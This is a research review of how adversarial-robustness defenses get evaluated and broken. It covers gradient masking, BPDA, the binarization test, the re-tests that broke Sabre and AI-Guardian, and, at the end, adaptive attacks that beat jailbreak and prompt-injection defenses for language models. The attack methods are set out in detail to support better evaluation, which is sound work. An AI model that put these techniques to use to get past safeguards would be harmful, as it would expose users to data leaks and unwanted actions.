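Reported robust accuracy can be far higher than true robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures correctly, but every picture has a permitted altered version that would fool it, so its true robust accuracy is 0%. Researchers run an attack that finds such a version for 110 of the pictures, and they report a robust accuracy of 89%. Their count is correct, and they may add a margin of error of about two percentage points, which would shrink to 0.6 points with 10,000 pictures. But the margin accounts only for the choice of pictures, not for the altered versions the attack failed to find.

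Running another attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only if it breaks pictures that earlier attacks did not. Suppose one attack breaks 110 of 1,000 pictures and a second breaks 100, including 40 that the first had already broken. Together they break 170, so robust accuracy is at most 83%. A table that lists the two attacks separately would show 89% and 90%, and most readers would take 89% as the result. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it. They also warn against running several nearly identical attacks, which lengthens the table without making the test much harder.

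*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to one bad step, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense have usually had to produce images that fool it, which is far more work. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a flaw in the evaluation should be enough to reject a robustness claim, because a new defense should be assumed not to work until shown otherwise. This standard would make the reviewer's job much more manageable.

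### How rounding can stop an attack without stopping the danger

Gradient masking is easiest to see in a defense that rounds its input. Suppose the defense rounds every color value in an image down to a multiple of 32 before passing the image to the classifier. This leaves eight possible levels and seems like a sensible way to remove small changes.

To keep the arithmetic simple, say the label depends on a single color value. The classifier answers "cat", correctly, if the rounded value is above 80. The original value is 100, and the attacker may change it by up to 8. A standard attack then goes as follows:

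1. It runs the classifier. The value 100 rounds to 96, which is 16 above the threshold, so the answer is "cat".
2. It calculates how that margin of 16 would change if the color value moved very slightly. Both 99.9 and 100.1 also round to 96, so the margin would not change, and the slope is zero.
3. It moves the color value in the direction that the slope indicates. A slope of zero indicates no direction, so the value stays at 100.
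4. It repeats this 20 times, or 20,000 times, and ends where it began.

The authors count the picture as robust, but 95 is within the attacker's limit and rounds to 64, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat". The rounding helped the attacker by turning a change of 5 into a change of 32.

Let $r(x)$ be the rounded value and $m(x)=r(x)-80$ the margin. The slope of the margin is $m'(x)=1\times r'(x)$, and $r'(x)$ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. In a real network, the slope of the whole classifier would replace the factor of 1. That slope may contain plenty of useful information, but all of it is lost when the slope is multiplied by zero.

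An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation). The attack uses the real rounding to work out the label, but uses a slope of 1 for the rounding to calculate which way to move. This approximation is reasonable because rounding leaves a value fairly close to where it started. In the example, the slope of the margin is now 1, so the attack lowers the color value in steps of 2, to 98, 96 and then 94, where it succeeds.

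Researchers can also mask gradients unintentionally, for instance by adding randomness or a component whose output barely responds to its input. The attacks then fail, as the researchers hoped, which gives them little reason to look for a mistake.

### Checks that need only the paper

Weak attacks often leave signs in the results that a reader can look for without running any code. Most of the following comparisons come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

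| Compare | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without an attack | It is no higher under attack | The attacker may leave the picture alone |
| Few and many attack steps | Accuracy falls, then levels off | A longer search can keep the best version found so far |
| Small and large permitted changes | Accuracy keeps falling, eventually to chance and then to zero | A larger limit still permits every smaller change |
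| Attacks that use gradients and attacks that see only the model's answers | Those with gradients do at least as well | They have all the information that the others have, and more |
| The model with and without the defense | The attack easily beats the undefended model | If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack |

The number of steps deserves scrutiny because authors choose it themselves. If the image classifier paper reported 54% after 10 steps, 49% after 20 and 45% after 40, the figure would still be falling, and the true one could be anywhere below 45%. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack improves. With a limit of 8, attacks with full access to the model usually stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, but one published attack needed a million. Attacks that rely only on the model's answers can need more than 100,000 queries.

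The simplest test is to allow very large changes to the image, because nobody expects a defense to survive them. An attacker who can change every color value by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, so the classifier can only guess. With changes of the full range, the attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and accuracy should be zero. If the defense still does well, the attack has failed to test it.

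Passing these checks is weak evidence in a defense's favor. Carlini and colleagues say that there are probably completely ineffective defenses that would satisfy the whole list, and that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy every item. They ask readers not to follow the list mechanically. A failed comparison is much more informative, especially when the result is mathematically impossible.

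### Sabre: what the paper showed

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters noise out of a picture and then reconstructs it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024, so its reviewers came from a field used to thinking about attackers. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the 2019 checklist, then found several results in the paper that could not be right. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he took the flaws in *Sabre*'s evaluation as clear signs of gradient masking.

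One graph shows accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Carlini reads it as showing over 60% accuracy when the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.5. Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) explains why this is impossible. No pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, so any classifier would then be right about 10% of the time. The 2019 checklist had used the same example.

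Another result shows 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras replied that their defense improves accuracy by removing noise from the pictures. That might explain the 94%, but the figure still doesn't measure robustness, because the attacks in the paper were less effective than leaving the pictures unchanged, which would have held accuracy to 83%.

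The paper's figures for its baselines, the models it compares with Sabre, were also wrong. To spot this, a reviewer needs some knowledge of earlier work or time to look it up. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to report the lowest accuracy that anyone has since measured for each older defense, and a reviewer can check this without any code.

The year before Sabre, the conference had accepted a similar paper. Its defense supposedly held attackers to a success rate of about 30% when they could change each pixel by 2.5, which is more than the full range of pixel values (0 to 1).

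IEEE S&P had meanwhile changed how it handled reviewers' doubts. Its *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference* says that reviewers were demanding too much. By that point in the 2023 cycle, the conference had accepted about 1.5% of papers outright and another 5% on condition of revisions. The organizers eliminated the revision decision. Instead, each accepted paper would appear with a public meta-review of under 500 words listing its strengths and the committee's concerns, and authors could publish a reply. The organizers hoped reviewers would accept more papers if the public could see their criticisms.

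Under these rules, a reviewer who thought a paper lacked an adaptive attack could note the omission instead of insisting on the experiment. A mention of the grey squares in Sabre's meta-review would therefore mean that the committee saw an impossible result and accepted the paper anyway. If the meta-review doesn't mention them, the committee probably never noticed. The new rules are unlikely to be the main reason Sabre was accepted, since the defense with the limit of 2.5 was accepted under the old ones. IEEE S&P also told reviewers that they did not have to read appendices, where Sabre reports its tests with parts of the defense removed.

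### Sabre: what only the code showed

The Sabre paper gave good reason to distrust its results, but the mistake that produced them was in the code. The evaluation applied BPDA, which substitutes a pretended slope for the real one, to Sabre's filter. Unlike rounding, the filter had a usable slope, so the substitute sent the attack in worse directions than the real slope would have. When Carlini removed BPDA from that one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

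Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete and published a new version. It included a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. This time the evaluation did not use BPDA, although rounding is the kind of component that needs it. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and the new version failed too.

The authors then said that the defense needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Carlini asked for the details six times in six weeks and also went to the program chairs, but did not get them. He published his account on 6 May 2024. In late May, a few days after the conference had ended, he received new code, which changed about 300 lines. He broke that version too, by disabling a single line, and added the attack to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

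The authors said they left the rounding out of the paper because it was not fundamental to their method and conference papers are short. Carlini replied that if the defense works only with the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if the rounding is unnecessary, the defense should have survived without it.

He seems to be right. When the attacker's limit is 0.3, which is usual for MNIST, the formula in the code rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white. This changes the image drastically, and it takes only one sentence to describe in a 19-page paper. The authors have a stronger defense on the first bug, since researchers do make mistakes when they clean up code for release. But they released several versions, and none supports the robustness that the paper reports.

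Reviewers could not have found the rounding step by reading the paper, because the paper didn't mention it. To find the misplaced BPDA, they would have had to read the evaluation code line by line and know what the technique is for. They could have spotted the impossible accuracies without reading the code or knowing about BPDA, and those accuracies were enough reason to send the paper back.

### Testing the attack instead of the defense

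When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues devised the binarization test to find out. They alter the defended model so that at least one picture is certain to fool it, then check whether the attack used to evaluate the defense can find one.

For the image classifier with its limit of 8, the test would work like this:

1. Take one picture and make many slightly altered copies that stay well inside the limit. Make one or more further copies that go right up to it.
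2. Keep the whole defended network except for its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a label.
3. Train a new last layer that answers "inside" for the picture and its slightly altered copies, and "edge" for the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the authors' attack on the new model, starting from the original picture. The attack succeeds if it finds a permitted version that the model calls "edge".
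5. Repeat for other pictures. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds.

The researchers planted every copy at the limit as a correct answer, so a good attack should score close to 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many guesses as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is good.

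The original evaluations of 13 published defenses were all flawed, and 11 of them failed the test. The lowest score the paper highlights is 0.04, for a defense by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The attack had missed a planted answer 96% of the time because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. With those settings held constant and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored a perfect 1.0 and cut the defense's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

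Another defense, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject suspicious pictures. An attack on it had to fool the classifier without setting off the detector, but the original attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the standard test and 0.63 on a version where it had to find pictures that the detector rejects. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

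The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had set it to move away from whatever label the model predicted, even when that label was wrong, so on some pictures it corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the altered model never makes a mistake on the original picture. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

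None of the 13 defenses had held up, so the results do not show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the defenses' accuracy. A low score means the attack may be missing something, and the reported accuracy should not be trusted until someone finds out why the score is low. Researchers can adjust the test's difficulty, so those who run it on their own work have some room to make it easy. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and reporting how well random search did.

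### What a certified guarantee adds

Some defenses come with a proof, usually called a certificate, that no permitted change to a given picture can alter its label. The share of pictures with a correct label and a valid proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose that attacks break 460 of 1,000 pictures and that 400 others have a correct label and a valid proof. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 54%, with 140 pictures still in doubt. A better attack can lower only the upper bound.

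When a paper offers a certificate, a reviewer has to check that the proof is right and that the code computes what the proof assumes, but no longer has to consider attacks that nobody has invented. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a valid certificate usually applies only to particular pictures, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one a user uploads. It also covers only the stated changes, so a certificate for color changes of up to 8 doesn't help if someone rotates the picture.

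Certificates also reduce performance. In 2019, certification methods mostly worked only on networks designed for them, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best uncertified defenses often had far better estimated robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2022 that certified defenses were still behind. The comparison is slightly unfair to certified defenses, because it sets their guaranteed minimum against an estimate that can only fall.

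### What fits into three hours

Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that an ICLR review takes about three hours. Nobody seems to have timed the checks described above, so the times below are rough guesses for a reviewer who knows the field.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the main text | 60 |
| Make the five comparisons in the paper's tables and graphs | 20 |
| Check the threat model, and whether the attacker knows the defense | 10 |
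| Look up the latest results against the main baselines | 25 |
| Think of an attack on this defense and see whether the authors tried it | 35 |
| Write the review | 30 |

The 20 minutes of comparisons would have been enough to catch both impossible accuracies in Sabre. The 35 minutes for thinking of an attack is the least certain estimate. A reviewer who has broken a similar defense might need five minutes, while one who has never attacked a model might not find an attack in a day.

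Reviewers don't have time to run the code. Even when authors supply it, a reviewer has to install it, get the model working and reproduce the reported figure before trying anything new. Without it, the reviewer has to rebuild the defense first, which takes far longer. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who attacked ICLR's 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

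The binarization test also requires code, but a paper's authors already have their own code running. If a conference asked them to report their test score next to that of random search, a reviewer could read both numbers in a minute, and a score of 0.04 would have been hard to miss.

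## Accepted image-classifier defenses that were later broken

Sabre is one of many published defenses that failed when attacked properly. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers re-tested dozens of others. Some held up, but many were broken, meaning that a stronger attack removed most of their claimed robustness. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each color value by up to about 8 out of 255, as in the earlier image-classifier example.

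### Ten detectors and nine ICLR papers

Some early defenses tried only to detect and reject altered images, not to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such defenses from the first seven papers to propose any. At the time, five of those papers were preprints, one had appeared at an ICLR workshop, and one had been accepted to the main ICLR conference.

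The main-conference paper added a second network, a detector that checked the classifier's inner layers for signs of tampering. It caught 99% of pictures altered by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an attack designed to fool both networks. It succeeded with changes about a third larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier, which were still too small to see.

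The attacks evaded all ten detection methods. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. The workshop paper's method worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its digit images are nearly always black, and the method detected the slight lightening that standard attacks cause there. On color photographs it found no difference between altered and ordinary pictures. The best method switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. On color photographs it forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, though people still could not see them.

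*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) comes closest to a census of one conference's defenses. It examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, excluding two with provable guarantees and one that made claims only about attackers who cannot see inside the model. The remaining nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. One of the six was a method for detecting altered images and was not intended as a defense.

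Thermometer encoding, one of the six defenses, replaces each color value with a row of on/off switches. Like rounding, this removes the slope that an attack follows. The paper reported 50% accuracy on attacked images for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training (training a model on attacked images). BPDA, which substitutes a usable slope, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone scored above 30%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

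Another defense resized and padded each picture at random. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy under attack on ImageNet and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative network to clean up pictures, from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which redraws handwritten digits before classifying them, was only partly broken, by an attack that worked 45% of the time.

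### Thirteen defenses, most with adaptive attacks

Researchers learned from these failures to test defenses with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They evaluated thirteen accepted defenses, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, which they chose to illustrate different ideas. They published the results for all thirteen, so they did not select for defenses that failed.

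Stronger attacks substantially weakened every defense tested. Under attack, the accuracy of an ensemble of networks based on error-correcting codes fell from 57% to under 5%. Another ensemble, tested with a smaller limit on the change to each pixel (about 2.5 on a 0–255 scale), fell from 48.4% to 0%. The original evaluation had stopped its main attacks on this ensemble after 10 steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. A defense that blends each picture with others fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% its underlying model achieved without it.

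Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defenses without new techniques, so they blamed the way the defenses had originally been tested. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. At least two of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack. A section called "adaptive attacks" therefore shouldn't be enough to satisfy a reviewer.

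### A defense that hides the slope

k-Winners Take All, an ICLR 2020 paper, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. This defense keeps only the largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer produces 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0 and keeps only the two largest, so the next layer receives 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third number to 3.2, the next layer receives 5.0, 0, 3.2 and 0 instead. The slope at the original picture does not reflect this jump, because the third number is switched off there and small changes to it have no effect.

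In a real network, thousands of these switches flip as the picture changes. The model's output therefore changes in many abrupt jumps, and the gradient between jumps gives little information about where the next one leads. The paper tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% for the version with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps and found that it succeeded only by chance. They then estimated the average slope over a wider area around each picture, using 20,000 small random changes. Averaging largely cancelled out the sudden jumps and left the general downhill direction. After 100 steps in this direction, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%, so adding the defense had removed nearly all of the protection.

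The original authors had also tried attacking the defended model without using its gradients. They altered images to fool a separately trained copy, then tried those images on the defended model. They called this the strongest attack of its kind, but it is often weak because networks trained from different starting points can differ a lot internally. An attack that repeatedly queried the defended model itself would have been a much better check.

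### An attack aimed at the wrong detector

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, also from ICLR 2020, did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors had done everything right and initially expected it to withstand their attacks.

The defense has an ordinary classifier and ten detectors, one for each label. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the dog detector scores it, and the system rejects the picture if the score is too low. To get a picture of a cat accepted as a dog, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the dog detector.

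The authors' own attack first altered a picture until the classifier got it wrong. Write $h_i(x')$ for the score that detector $i$ gives the altered picture $x'$, $y$ for the true label and $f(x')$ for the classifier's answer. The attack then tried to increase the quantity on the left, although success depends on the one on the right:

$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad h_{f(x')}(x')$$

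Suppose the classifier now calls the cat a dog, the dog detector gives a score of 0.2, the truck detector gives 0.6, and the system requires 0.8 to accept a picture (the figures are invented). The attack raises the truck detector's score to 0.9 because that score was already the highest. But the system checks only the dog detector's score, so it rejects the picture, and the authors record a success for the defense. Running the attack for more steps would not reliably help, since it can reach its goal without fooling the system.

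Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance, such as "dog". Their attack pushed the classifier toward that label and then raised the score of the label's detector. They repeated this for each of the other eight wrong labels and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defense, which uses only the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack could lower these figures much further.

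The Odds are Odd, an ICML 2019 paper with a similar mistake, reported a detector that caught 71.4% of altered pictures. Standard attacks tend to make a model either unusually confident in the wrong label or barely in favor of it, and the detector looked for both signs. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until the model's scores matched those of an ordinary picture with a different label and stayed stable when noise was added. The detector caught none of these pictures.

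### One standard attack for fifty models

Tailoring an attack to every defense takes expertise, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks follow gradients and adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one searches at random using only the model's scores.

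One of the gradient attacks deals with a common accidental form of masking. Let $z_i$ be the model's score for label $i$, $p_i$ the probability it calculates from the scores, and $y$ the true label. Most attacks follow the slope of a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost exactly 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so the computer rounds the whole slope to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing a single label. AutoAttack's alternative is to increase

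$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so its value stays the same. One model in the study kept 89% accuracy under the attack that used the first formula and 0% under the one that used the second. Its authors had reported 31.4%.

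Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers at machine learning and computer vision conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ICCV and CVPR. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower accuracy under attack than originally reported. Thirteen fell short by more than 10 percentage points, including eight that fell short by more than 30. Accuracy was also more than 10 points lower than reported in seven of nine tests of randomized models.

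Most of the other losses were small, and the median drop across the 46 models in the main results was about 4 points. Many of these models used some form of adversarial training, which helps explain why they did much better than the defenses in the earlier studies. Selection may also have helped, since some defenses went untested because their authors did not reply or could not supply a model.

AutoAttack can also fail to show that a defense is fully broken. It reduced the robust accuracy of a version of k-Winners Take All from 52.4% to 18.5%, while the attack designed for that defense reduced it to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and do not claim it is the best possible attack.

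### Defenses that adjust to each picture

AutoAttack was designed for models that stay fixed after training. A newer group of defenses, called adaptive test-time defenses, adjusts the picture or the network every time someone submits a picture. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine recent examples, chosen to represent the main varieties. Six had appeared at main conferences, one at a workshop and two only as preprints. The results for the six main-conference papers were:

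| Defense | Accepted at | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | NeurIPS | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control (limit of 2) | ICLR | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Anti-adversaries | AAAI | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | ICLR | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Natural supervision | ICCV | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purification | ICML | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

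The last column matters most. Three of the six defenses started from an already robust model and either added no robustness or slightly reduced it. Readers who saw only the reported figure would have credited the new defense with robustness that came from adversarial training. The other three started from models with no robustness. Score-based purification added a good deal of robustness, but it took 176 times as long to run, and ordinary adversarially trained models did better.

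Two of the inflated results came from a misunderstanding about AutoAttack, which returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. Both evaluations ran AutoAttack on the model without the defense and then tested the defended model on the output. Because the undefended model was already fairly robust, most of the test pictures were unaltered. This procedure gave the stable neural ODE a robust accuracy of 60.9%. The figure was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the altered pictures, including those that had not fooled the undefended model.

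### AI-Guardian's secret

In AI-Guardian, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2023, the defender covers certain pixels of each image with a secret pattern. The network has learned to give scrambled labels to images with this pattern, and the defender unscrambles them. An attacker may study the network and send images to the protected system, but does not know the pattern, its position or how the labels are scrambled.

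Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three:

1. He changed one pixel at a time and compared the system's scores. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern must cover that pixel. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so this took 785 queries.
2. He measured how easily small changes could turn each digit into each other digit. The easiest change revealed the scrambled label, because the network had learned to switch to it when it saw the pattern.
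3. He adjusted a guess at the pattern until his own copy of the system gave the same scores as the real one.

All three steps worked on all 100 models trained for the test. Once the secret was known, a standard attack reduced accuracy on the authors' own models to 0%. Carlini also says that the attack reduced robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is probably the share of attempts that failed to produce the wrong label he chose, since 92% succeeded. The defense's authors acknowledged that the attack worked.

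The AI-Guardian paper did not meet the 2019 checklist's condition for keeping a secret, because its authors neither tried to extract the secret with queries nor argued that doing so would be hard. A reviewer could have asked for an extraction test without designing the three steps above.

### A preprint, and a mistake in the attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of its different layers. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2024, and the defense failed when other researchers re-tested it that November. There is no sign that a committee had accepted the paper by then, so the failure is not evidence about peer review.

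The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense looked promising, partly because image changes that made the model see a cat looked like a cat, as they often do with robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the attack originally used to test it scored only 60% on the binarization test, because the defense's noise and its rule for combining guesses were both masking the gradient. They replaced the rule with a simple average, found pictures that fooled this easier model, and then tried them on the real one. They also averaged over the noise and ran more steps. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. These figures come from only 100 test pictures, but the drops are far too large to be chance.

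The first version of this critique was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the changes could be ten times larger than the defense allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. Claims to have broken a defense also need checking, but this is much easier than checking a defense, because anyone with the altered pictures can measure how far they are from the originals and see what label the model gives them. Zhang and colleagues now save the pictures and check them with a separate program.

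### How many failed

| Re-evaluation | What it tested | Where it had appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detection methods from 7 papers | 1 ICLR paper, 1 workshop paper, 5 preprints | All 10 evaded; 5 added no robustness |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 papers | ICLR 2018 | 6 fully broken, 1 partly, 2 held up |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defenses | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | All 13 substantially weakened |
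| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 non-random models | Leading machine learning and vision conferences | 13 lost over 10 points; 36 lost less or nothing |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 test-time defenses | 6 main-conference papers, 1 workshop paper, 2 preprints | 4 lost over half their reported accuracy; 4 weakened the original model |
| Carlini, 2023 | AI-Guardian | IEEE S&P 2023 | Broken |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Ensemble everything everywhere | Preprint | Largely broken |

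These counts can't be added together, because the studies overlap (k-Winners Take All appears in two of them) and use different standards of failure. Most also don't show how often accepted defenses fail in general, because researchers who break defenses tend to choose ones that look interesting or weak. Carlini says he picked AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and it was obviously insecure.

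The two broadest studies found quite different failure rates. At ICLR 2018, the defenses in seven of nine papers failed, or seven of twelve if the three that Athalye and colleagues set aside are counted as sound. Among Croce and Hein's 49 models, 27% lost more than 10 points, but that is a minimum for this group, since a tailored attack might have broken more. Much of the difference comes from the kind of defense. Variations on adversarial training usually lost a few points, while new methods meant to avoid it often lost nearly all their robustness.

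### The defenses that held up

Committees accepted the successful defenses too. ICLR 2018 accepted the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues alongside the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. The method looks for the network settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the model is and $\delta$ is any permitted change to the picture. In practice, the program attacks each training picture, adjusts the network to label the attacked picture correctly, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what the paper claimed, and measured 47%. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the figure only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Later versions with extra training data did better, and one of them still had 59.5% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 62.5%.

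The claim was roughly true, although an accuracy of 44% is far from safe and the protection is weaker against kinds of changes the model did not see in training. A reader comparing ICLR 2018 papers by their reported results would have preferred thermometer encoding, with its 80%, so the false claims made a more accurate one look worse than it was.

Randomized smoothing has held up as well. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, often around 1,000, and takes the classifier's most common answer. This gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for changes up to a certain size. IEEE S&P and ICML both accepted early papers on such guarantees in 2019. The method takes a lot of computation and, like other certified defenses, performs less well. On simple pictures, though, a proof can leave little uncertainty about robust accuracy. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study,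 true robust accuracy is at least 93.32% according to a proof and at most 93.96% according to AutoAttack.

Some of the broken defenses may contain useful ideas. Tramèr and colleagues say their attacks do not show that the underlying techniques are worthless. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, had reported about 35% accuracy under attack without adversarial training, and their attack reduced this to 15%. When they attacked only the classifier inside ME-Net, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never been trained on attacked pictures. They called this quite remarkable, since an ordinary classifier would normally drop to about zero.

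### What is known about newer defenses

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it had more than 120 models in November 2022. Its rules exclude models whose gradients are zero, models with random components and models that adjust themselves to each image, because standard attacks can give misleading results for them. Many of the defenses described above fall into one of these groups. A high rank is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness, but the leaderboard excludes many of the designs most likely to mislead reviewers.

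That count is four years old, so it does not show the leaderboard's state in 2026. None of these re-evaluations includes a defense accepted in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show how often new ones fail. The most recently accepted defense to fail among the cases here is Sabre, from 2024. I expect some newly accepted defenses to fail in the same ways, because even with better tools, each defense still needs an attack designed for it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack, which had been public for four years, and it still overstated their defense's robustness more than fivefold.

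## Accepted language-model and privacy protections that failed later tests

By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new image defenses with some kind of adaptive attack. Many researchers who later built defenses for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this testing worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

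### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. A model working as the user's assistant may then leak private data or delete files. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

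At least four of the twelve had passed peer review: Circuit Breakers (NeurIPS 2024), DataSentinel (IEEE S&P 2025), MELON (ICML 2025) and PIGuard (ACL 2025). Nasr and colleagues cite four others, StruQ, Meta SecAlign, RPO and Spotlighting, as preprints, though some may have passed review too. The remaining four are a Google product (Model Armor), two publicly downloadable models (Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard), and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text and comes from an online guide by one of the study's authors.

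| Defense | Where it had appeared | Success of earlier or fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | IEEE S&P 2025 | Near 0% | Every case tested |
| MELON | ICML 2025 | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | ACL 2025 | 0% | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preprint | 2% | 96% |
| Model Armor | Google product | 28% | 90% |

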